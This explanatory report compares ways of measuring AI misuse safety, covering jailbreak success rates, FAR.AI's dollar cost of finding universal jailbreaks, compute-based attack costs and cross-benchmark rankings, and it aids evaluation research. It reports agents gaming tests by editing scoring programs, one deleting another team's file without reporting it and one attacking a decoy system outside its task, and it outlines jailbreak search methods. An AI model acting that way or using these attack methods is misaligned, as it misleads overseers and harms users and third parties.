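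The same model could do well or badly depending on which of these measures is used. Suppose any attempt has a 5% chance of success, whatever the request. The model would score 5% on a measure like Gray Swan's. If testers counted a request as broken when any of five runs succeeded, it would score 23%. On FAR.AI's leaderboard it would probably have no universal jailbreak, because no attack would get near the 75% threshold.

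Even within one event, the success rate depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per participant, and a company can look safer by reporting the lower rate. Gray Swan counts 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million competition attempts, or 2.8%. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once.

The leaderboards also differ in how they judge replies. Arena had other models grade each run. FAR.AI compared its automated judge's verdicts with human labels and reported the judge's error rates for each model separately, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

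### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The index combines Artificial Analysis's versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with its own new test, AA-Safety-Adversarial. The new test checks whether a model still refuses when someone uses common jailbreak techniques. Part of the index therefore measures resistance to attack, but the index is not an attack success rate.

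*FORTRESS* (2025) shows how such a test can measure both harmful answers and needless refusals. Experts wrote adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities, in categories based on American and international law. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart to check whether a model simply refuses the whole subject. In the original version, according to Scale AI, a panel of language models judges each reply against criteria written for that request, which should make it harder for an empty answer to count as a successful attack.

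Artificial Analysis computes its score as a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones. It includes the compliance rate so that over-refusal lowers the score, but gives the refusal rate more weight.

The mean makes very different models look alike. Suppose refusals made up two-thirds of the score. A model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 88.7, the same as a model that refused 88% and answered 90%. The second complies with six times as many harmful requests, which matters a lot to someone worried about misuse and much less to a company choosing a model for ordinary office work. Readers need both rates to tell these models apart.

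The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including help with hacking, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This sensibly avoids the problem with Chu and colleagues' requests, because people are less likely to disagree about whether an answer was harmful. Artificial Analysis developed the wider list of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, and plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks.

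It tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters, to imitate a motivated attacker, who could do the same. A closed model's score can therefore include the effect of its developer's filters, while an open-weight model's score depends on the model alone. This means a gap between the scores is not evidence that the closed model had better refusal training. The gap is also a poor guide to how the two would compare if a company offered the open-weight model with filters.

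The comparison may make open-weight models look safer than they are, because testing a model's existing refusals does not measure how easily an attacker could train them away.

### What a comparable figure needs

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish. Their recommendations, and the reporting checklist that Monteuuis and colleagues propose, suggest that a paper should include:

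- The definition of a harmful reply, and evidence that answering each test request would meet it. If the requests are private, outside experts can check a sample.
- The exact version of the model, its settings and standing instructions, and whether filters were running.
- What access the attacker had, how many calls to the model each attack used, including calls spent developing it, and how the testers combined several attempts into one result.
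- The success rate of the plain requests with the same number of attempts.
- The judge's settings, how many verdicts it gave on each reply, and its error rates for each model and attack.
- The number of requests, with a margin of error that also reflects variation between repeated runs.

The most useful addition to published results would be a record of every attempt and the judge's verdict on it. With only the final percentage, a reader cannot convert a best-of-392 score into a single-attempt score or correct for a judge that was too lenient with one model. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing records were not detailed enough.

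## Is the cost of breaking a model a better measure than a success rate?

Security engineers have long measured the strength of a system by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. Anyone could in principle break a 128-bit encryption key by guessing every possible key, but this would take around 10³⁸ guesses, so the key is safe in practice.

A work factor is most useful when every system can be broken eventually. Davies found that the UK institute's attackers broke every model they tried, but some models took minutes and others took hours. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should make attacks cost more than realistic attackers are willing to pay, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

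Hours of expert work are hard to compare between teams. FAR.AI therefore measures the effort in dollars, and Ehghaghi and colleagues measure it in computation.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked the flagship models of four companies with 67 common jailbreak techniques. According to its *AI Security Leaderboard*, these were 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions that make compliance more likely, 17 ways of transforming the text and 6 follow-up messages. There are more than 100 million ways to combine them. The testers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

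The test had 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. Trying every combination on every goal would have taken over two million conversations, so FAR.AI tested in three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight goals per domain. It advanced in a domain if it worked on at least half of them.
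2. The survivors faced 24 new goals in that domain, again with a pass mark of half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72. Those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
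| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are the amounts spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, so most of the difference in price comes from how often the combinations worked. In effect, the price is based on a different kind of success rate, the share of attacks that achieve most of the goals. An ordinary attack success rate is the share of goals that at least one attack achieves.

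The price of breaking a model can reveal differences that a simpler test misses. FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak. Grok complied with 15 of the 360 requests, Fable with none, and Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, so those last two were equally safe by that test.

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference against the weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the expert combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The published prices are for the random search, so they do not reflect this advantage. The expert relied on a small set of effective techniques, and more of the resulting jailbreaks worked in three or more domains. But the expert and random combinations did best on much the same pairs of model and domain (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs), so experience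 mainly helped exploit weaknesses that the random search had also found.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The judge may be part of the reason, since it missed 33% of the real biology successes in a sample that people checked. If it missed a third of the successes of every attack, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology goals would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. Its mistakes can't be that evenly spread, though, because it passed ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. The companies' filters are probably a bigger reason, because they blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests on every model before the model could answer.

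FAR.AI used the same techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model's safeguards must stop every known or easily found combination of the techniques from reliably getting practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection that other companies already use, such as filters on requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning. FAR.AI says that passing does not make a model secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

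### Where the $14,200 comes from

Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found doesn't work when the number is zero. For those cases FAR.AI uses a second, more elaborate estimate. It imagines an attacker who tries combinations in random order, tests each one cheaply, and pays for a full test only if the first one goes well. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak is

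$$\text{cost} \approx c\,\big[K_1+s\,(K_2-K_1)\big]\times\frac{N}{W}\times D$$

*c* is the average price of one attempt. The cheap test takes *K*₁ = 8 attempts, the full test takes *K*₂ = 103, and *s* is the share of combinations that pass the cheap test, so the square bracket is the average number of attempts per combination. *N* is the number of combinations in the pool and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try about *N*/*W* combinations. *D* is at least 1 and increases the cost if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another.

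Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and 10% of combinations pass the cheap test. The attacker then needs an average of 17.5 attempts per combination, which cost 35 cents. If 20 in 1,000 combinations are universal, the attacker will test about 50 combinations to find a universal one and spend $17.50. If *D* is 2, the estimate rises to $35.

The last step is debatable. An attacker who picks at random from a fixed pool is as likely to pick one of 20 near-copies as one of 20 unrelated jailbreaks. The number of distinct ideas seems to matter more to the developer, who could block all the near-copies with one fix.

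When no combination works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then sets *W* to 3, using the same rule of three that bounds the failure rate after a test with no failures. If none of 1,000 random combinations worked, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3 in 1,000 would. An attacker would need to try at least 333 on average, and the cost of those attempts is the lower bound on the cost of breaking the model.

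FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but its calculation only bounds the average cost. If 3 combinations in 1,000 did work, an attacker who spent a tenth of that would have about a 10% chance of finding one.

The $14,200 figure is also not specific to Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI gives the same figure for Grok and Gemini on biology, although the formula includes each model's own price per attempt. The figure is best read as the point where testing stopped, and it can't show which of the two strongest models is more robust. A success rate of 0% for both wouldn't show this either.

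Even where jailbreaks exist, the price depends on how FAR.AI calculates it. Cyber was Grok's weakest domain by the simple average, at $24 per universal jailbreak, but the elaborate estimate was $206, the most of the four domains where testers found one. The ranking of the models is more stable. When FAR.AI varied the thresholds and the number of attempts, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two models had no price.

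### Measuring effort in computation

Dollar prices depend on what companies charge. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations. They add up the operations for the target's replies, any model that helps write the attack, and the judge. They plot the share of harmful goals achieved against the average computation used per goal, and find the amount needed to reach 50%.

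They tested ten small open models with three attacks, each limited to ten steps. The attack that uses the least compute picks from a set of fixed templates. PAIR has a second model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. GCG, the automated search from 2023, needs the target's weights and runs 128 candidate prompts through the model at every step.

One comparison was between Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. Computation is in trillions of operations.

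| Attack | Success, original | Success, extra safety training | Computation for 50%, original | Computation for 50%, extra safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

The extra training made the model safer against PAIR but more vulnerable to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG finds strings of tokens that look nothing like ordinary language.

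The success rates alone show this reversal, but the amount of computation helps show how much it matters. On the safety-trained model, GCG needs almost eight times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%. An attacker who wanted to reach 50% with the least computation would use the templates on either version, and they need slightly more computation on the safety-trained one. GCG's improved success rate matters more to an attacker whose goals the templates can't achieve.

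The method can also compare attacks that never reach 50%, by taking the average risk over the whole range of computation and dividing it by the computation spent. On one version of the open model Tulu 3, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% within ten steps, so the first measure was infinite for both. On the second measure, PAIR scored about seven times as high as GCG.

Computation is a less natural measure when the models differ in size. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. But each run of the larger model takes about 15 times as much computation, so most of the increase would have occurred even if it were no harder to break. The larger model was somewhat harder to break, since GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, though the templates still succeeded 94% of the time.

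The choice of harmful requests seems to matter less than the choice of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated their tests on a second benchmark, and the two rankings of the models had a correlation of at least 0.91 on every measure, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, the ten models included some very weak ones, which makes a similar order easier to get, and both benchmarks used the same attacks and judge. The two versions of Qwen3-4B did change places when the attack changed.

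An overall figure for the computation needed to break a model can also hide weak areas. With templates, reaching a 50% success rate against the safety-trained Qwen model took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

### What a jailbreak is worth to an attacker

The cost of finding a jailbreak does not measure how much harm it could do. FAR.AI's judge checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help someone who already had a search engine. A $58 jailbreak might produce only what a freely available model would provide, while a $50,000 one might produce working help that attackers can't get elsewhere.

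The Frontier Model Forum's proposed scale, which Ferreira reported in November 2026, would grade each jailbreak on this capability gain, its scope and its ease of deployment. Ease of deployment doesn't measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, since an expert might spend weeks finding one that anyone can then copy and paste.

Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in June, when it made Fable 5 available again after the export controls. It describes the scale as an early draft developed with the partners in Glasswing, its software-security project. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale covers cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea with two decades of scoring software flaws.

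A severity scale can help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first. But it applies only to jailbreaks that someone has found, so it cannot replace a measure of how hard jailbreaks are to find.

### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's price is for an attacker who already has its toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect the techniques, write the software that combines them and build a judge, and their time could easily be worth more than $58. FAR.AI therefore treats the dollar figures as a guide to relative difficulty.

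The measured price may overstate what a more skilled attacker would have to pay. FAR.AI excluded attacks that learn from the target's replies, such as the automated search in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, because they were too expensive to run across so many combinations and goals. It acknowledges that these attacks can work where static attacks stop making progress. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. That model is one of the two that FAR.AI's toolkit could not break, so a different toolkit would have produced a different price for it.

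Detection could raise the cost considerably. An attacker who worked through 333 combinations would send about 2,700 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks in the cheap tests alone. If the company banned each account after 50 such requests, the attacker would need more than 50 accounts. FAR.AI's price covers the replies, but not the accounts or the risk of being reported to the police. An attacker may also move to a model with weaker safeguards.

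The cost of breaking a model also depends on what its developer charges. If two models were equally hard to jailbreak but one cost ten times as much per reply, the more expensive one would look ten times as robust. A developer could halve its model's apparent robustness by halving its prices.

A price in dollars goes out of date as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of attacks fell tenfold in a year, $14,200 would become about $1,400. FAR.AI's figure might fall more slowly, because it consists of payments for the target's replies, and a new flagship model may cost as much as the last one. But adaptive attacks rely on the models that attackers use to write and revise their prompts, and those do get cheaper.

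## Do the two definitions rank the same models differently?

A buyer's choice of score would hardly matter if the models that do the least harm in ordinary use were also the hardest to break. Published results suggest that the two scores often agree about which companies' models are safest but can disagree about particular models. There is little evidence of real reversals because few testers have measured both kinds of safety on the same models.

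### When an attack changes the order

The industry group MLCommons comes close to a direct comparison by testing each model twice. Its jailbreak benchmark scores a model's replies to hazardous requests, first without any jailbreak and then with a standard set of jailbreaks, using the same judge both times. MLCommons calls the drop in the safety score the "Resilience Gap".

In version 0.5, a draft for checking the method, jailbreaks lowered the average score by 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and by 25.27 points for five models that also accept images. Of the text models, 35 received a lower grade under attack. The attacks compromised every model at least sometimes, including the four whose grades didn't fall. MLCommons planned to release the full version 1.0 in early 2026.

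An average gap does not tell us whether the models changed places. Suppose model 1 has the higher score without an attack. If *b* is a model's score without an attack and *g* is its Resilience Gap, the two models swap places when

$$g_1-g_2 > b_1-b_2$$

A model that falls from 99 to 70 will drop behind one that falls from 95 to 80, but the order would stay the same if every model lost exactly 19.81 points. The announcement of version 0.5 gives averages for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether any models changed places.

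The gap is also a poor way to rank models. A model that scores 60 without an attack and 55 with one has a gap of only 5 points, but it is less safe in both tests than a model that falls from 99 to 70.

Even the first of the two tests does not quite measure average-case safety, because few ordinary requests are hazardous. A model could refuse every hazardous request and still delete a user's files by mistake.

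### Near-ties on easy tests

Two models are most likely to swap ranks when their scores without an attack are close, and good models now have very close scores on easy tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives results for six models on HELM Safety, a set of five tests run by Stanford University. The table shows three of the tests, and the best possible score is 1. SimpleSafetyTests consists of plainly harmful requests, HarmBench is a jailbreak benchmark, and XSTest checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful.

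| Model | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s ranks on two tests, and *n* is the number of models, then without ties it is

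$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It equals 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench it is about 0.93, allowing for the tie at the top. Only one pair clearly swaps places. DeepSeek R1 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by one point on the plain requests but loses to it by 18 on HarmBench.

The gaps between the models' scores change far more than their order. DeepSeek R1 is two points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the plain requests but 45 points behind on HarmBench. Someone who saw only the first test might choose DeepSeek R1 because it is cheaper, without realising that it offers much less protection. An average over many tests can hide the same weakness. Grok 4 averages 0.84 over all five HELM tests but scored only 0.40 on HarmBench.

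DeepSeek R1's one-point lead over Gemini could easily be luck. Suppose one model's true rate of harmful responses is 0.5% and another's is 0.8%. If testers send each model 1,000 requests, the safer model will score worse about 16% of the time. Some apparent reversals in ranking between an easy test and a hard one will therefore be sampling error. Testers also need far more data to confirm a reversal between two good models than between two bad ones.

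Tests of the same general kind can also rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro came fourth on HarmBench but first on HELM's AnthropicRedTeam test, which uses messages people wrote to provoke an earlier model into misbehaving. All six models scored at least 0.96 on AnthropicRedTeam, so its ranking also rests on small differences.

### Ties in the worst case

Models can tie on worst-case results too, at the bottom of the scale. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute held a public competition to make AI agents misbehave. Participants tried to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models, and about 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

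In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's competitions, Zou (2025) reports that attackers broke every agent. If one successful attack is enough to count a model as unsafe, all the models are unsafe and rank equally.

Testers can still rank the models by the share of attempts that succeed, which was about 3.4% across the competition. But this is an average over the attempts that participants happened to make. Comparisons between average-case and worst-case rankings nearly always use a less strict measure like this one for the worst case.

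Zou estimates that between 15% and 50% of attacks also work on other models. An attacker who might be banned for repeated failures on a strong model can therefore develop an attack on a weaker one first. A model that looks much harder to break when attackers start from nothing may lose some of its lead once they have attacks developed on other models.

### Training away the common failures

Developers mostly learn about the failures that occur often, and fixing those lowers the average risk fastest. Suppose that 1,000 kinds of request can make a model do harm, and ten of them cause 99% of the harm in ordinary use. One developer trains the model to handle those ten correctly, which cuts the average risk by 99% but leaves 990 kinds that an attacker can use. Another developer fixes 900 of the rare kinds instead, which cuts the average risk by less than 1% but leaves an attacker only 100. The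 first model is much safer in ordinary use, but the second probably takes longer to break.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 gave fewer unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing than GPT-5 in real traffic but more on the company's challenging prompts. This resembles a reversal between average-case and worst-case rankings, though no attacker was involved.

A similar pattern appears when agents cheat at their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures how often agents with tools pass a task's test without doing the work, for example by editing the program that scores them. Some models almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still solve the task honestly. If so, a model's average rate of cheating on ordinary tasks would depend on how many of them are hard.

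The benchmark's designers also closed loopholes in the test environment, which lowered the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. Closing loopholes is a sensible way to prevent harm, but it doesn't change the agent, so the same model might cheat again wherever a loophole remains.

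### Protection for a few kinds of harm

A filter for weapons requests can improve a model's worst-case score while barely changing its average. Such requests are very rare in ordinary use, but on a test made up entirely of them, the filter might cut the rate of harmful responses from 100% to nearly zero. Another model with better training but no filter could do less harm in everyday use and still score far worse on that test.

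FAR.AI's leaderboard, which covers only weapons and cyberattacks, is therefore a weaker guide to how a model handles harassment or fraud.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows how much the choice of harm can matter. Over the two kinds of attack that all three Claude models faced, Fable 5 was the most robust, with successful attacks on 2.72% of attempts. The rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. But their weaknesses hardly overlapped:

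- Opus 4.8 did worst on child safety, where 10.78% of attempts succeeded, and next worst on cybersecurity, at 9.24%. It also gave way on technical and operational requests, such as those about ransomware and software exploits. Both Fable models had success rates near zero on those technical requests, probably with help from Anthropic's hacking filters.
- Fable 5.1 gave way most often on requests that an attacker could make sound reasonable. One-shot persuasion succeeded on 45.6% of its requests for psychological manipulation.
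- Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, although it was the best overall.

A test could therefore rank any one of these models last if its requests came from the right category. However, the attacks on Fable 5.1 came from a newer attacking model, which may account for part of its higher rate.

These results all come from attacks, so they do not show that the two definitions rank models in opposite orders, but they make such a reversal more likely whenever the harms in an attack test differ from those in ordinary use.

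### What refusing more can buy

A model can also become harder to exploit by answering fewer prompts. In the same study, Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of the attempts made by a search that revised its prompts, while Fable 5 responded to only 56.1%. On the prompts that each model answered, the search succeeded at almost the same rate, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against this attack therefore came from responding less often.

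Unanswered prompts don't explain all of Fable 5's robustness. When the attacker used one-shot persuasion, the success rate on answered prompts was 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.7% for Fable 5. Fable 5 seems to have been better at recognising harmful requests in persuasive wording, as well as more likely to give no answer.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both definitions of safety, since it would do no harm with or without an attacker. Refusals can reverse a ranking only when the average-case score also counts needless refusals as failures, as part of the Artificial Analysis index does. Such a score measures usefulness as well as safety.

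The clearest figures on this trade-off come from *FORTRESS*, the 2025 test that pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. It gives every model a risk score and an over-refusal score from 0 to 100, and lower is better for both. The paper covers 26 models and picks out four in its summary:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
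| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

The two scores rank these four models in exactly opposite orders, though the models were chosen in the paper to illustrate the trade-off and all four are now outdated. The best model depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats o1 only if a point of risk counts more than about 2.2 times as much as a point of over-refusal, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats o1 only if a point of over-refusal counts almost 12 times as much as a point of risk, which is much harder to defend for requests about weapons and terrorism.

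A robust model does not have to refuse harmless requests. In the HELM results, GPT-5 had the best score on HarmBench and scored 0.97 on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals. The rank correlation between the two tests was only 0.03 across the six models, so better protection against jailbreaks was not associated with more needless refusals. DeepSeek R1 had the worst XSTest score of the six but a very low over-refusal score on FORTRESS, so tests of over-refusal also appear to disagree with each other, though the models' XSTest scores were only four points apart.

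The way testers collect attacks can also affect how models rank. Experts developed the FORTRESS prompts by attacking existing models, which puts those models and similar ones at a disadvantage. To limit this bias, they divided the work roughly equally between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers.

### Cheating and helping an attacker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests models both for misuse and for cheating on ordinary tasks. Nobody attacks the agent in the cheating test. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan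 runs each variant five times.

An agent that cheats on a task gives its user something other than what they wanted, whereas a jailbroken model does what its user wants when it should have refused. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that cheating could mislead people when it is hard to check whether a task has succeeded. Training a model to refuse requests about weapons would not obviously stop it from cheating at office work.

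FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in more than half of OpenAI's test runs without production safeguards, the model attacked a decoy system outside its task. It could be very hard for an outsider to misuse and still do harm without being misused.

Gray Swan's summary of the tracker gives both kinds of result for three models from November 2026. Each misuse figure is the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards.

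| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The order is the same in every column, so the rank correlation is 1. But two unrelated rankings of three models have a one-in-six chance of matching exactly, and two of these models are closely related and come from the same company. The cheating rates of Astra and Sol are also too close to separate. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has an error range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

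In the wider results on cheating, companies rank in much the same order as in FAR.AI's results on jailbreaks. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. FAR.AI had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models the hardest to break, followed by Google's and then xAI's. The two tests covered different versions of the models, but the similarity suggests that companies that put more work into one kind of safety also tend to do better on the other.

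Some models are exceptions to their company's pattern, so a buyer who went by the company's name alone could choose badly. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than Gemini 4 Neon. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

Prompt injection is the best candidate for a real reversal in the tracker. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against it, although they cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, a company choosing an agent to read email from strangers might prefer a Gemini model, while one choosing an agent for unsupervised programming might prefer GPT-6.2 Astra. But Faisal does not give prompt injection rates for the Gemini models or their main rivals, so the reversal could be large or trivial.

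The bottom of the ranking changed less. Prompt injections succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases, apparently with 15 attempts per case. It was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November competition, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% for the hardest, GPT-6.1 Terra. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also lists Nvidia's open-weight models among those that cheat the most.

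### Does either score mainly track capability?

Two safety scores could agree simply because both rise with a model's general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that many of the benchmarks were closely correlated with it, so a company could present ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety. In 2026 Cisco also warned that many safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability than with safety itself.

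The 2025 agent competition suggests that resistance to attack is at least partly separate from capability. Davies reported that scores on a difficult science test explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the calculation covered all 22 models, a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from zero to about 42%. Capability probably wasn't the main influence, but the competition does not establish that its influence is small.

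Other results also suggest that capability is a poor explanation. Grok 4 was one of the most capable models of its time, yet it had the lowest HarmBench score of the six models in the HELM table. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the newest of the three models was the least robust.

Attacks can succeed more often against more capable models. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) describes tests on five simulated teams of agents that did work such as travel planning and programming. In each run, one adversarial agent tried to manipulate the others into taking a particular harmful action. It succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model, and the more capable models were more likely to carry out the harmful action.

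One possible reason is that an agent has to be competent to do serious damage. If *c* is the share of attacks in which the agents go along with the request, and *k* is the share of those in which they manage to carry it out, then

$$\text{ASR} = c \times k$$

A weak model that goes along with 80% of attacks but completes only half of the actions it attempts has an attack success rate of 40%. A stronger model that goes along with 60% and completes 95% of the actions it attempts has a rate of 57%. The stronger model resists more often but looks less safe because it is better at completing the actions. If the weak model became more capable without resisting more often, its attack success rate would rise. Testers can separate resistance from capability by recording attempted actions as well as completed ones.

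On tests of cheating, more capable models probably score better. If models cheat mainly when they can't find an honest solution, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests, a more capable model will cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it can solve more of them, even if it is just as willing to cheat when stuck. For example, if two models each cheat on a tenth of the tasks they can't solve, and one is stuck on 40% of the tasks and the other on 10%, their measured rates will be 4% and 1%.

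The tracker's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, but better training could also have caused the drop. Grok 4.7's high rate suggests that ability alone does not ensure a low rate. A better test would give stronger models harder tasks, so that all the models got stuck about equally often.

A falling rate could also mean that testers are missing more of the cheating. UK AISI warns that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or try harder to hide it. Its researchers check for cheating in their own capability tests by reading the records by hand, and this check becomes harder as the tasks get longer.

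## Should a misuse score assume real attackers or the strongest possible one?

Expert attackers can break almost any model, but most people who misuse AI do not use expert methods, so a score against the strongest possible attacker is a poor guide to how much misuse to expect. But a score against typical attackers can miss the few who matter most. Which score to use depends on who attacks AI systems, how hard they try and whether they help one another.

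### Do attackers use the methods researchers study?

Before chatbots became popular, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers had published many powerful attacks on machine-learning systems, while simple tactics were enough for real attackers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI went wrong, and found none that involved adversarial examples.

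Apruzzese and colleagues also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently, about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

They also argue that researchers do a poor job of measuring the resources an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Of 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars and none counted people's time.

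The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that no attacks occurred, since victims may never notice an attack that works. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, still relies on their finding of no concrete evidence that real intruders do this.

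Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. A defence that fails against a gradient attack could therefore also fail against someone who doesn't know about gradient attacks, though the random search would probably take longer.

### Who misuses language models?

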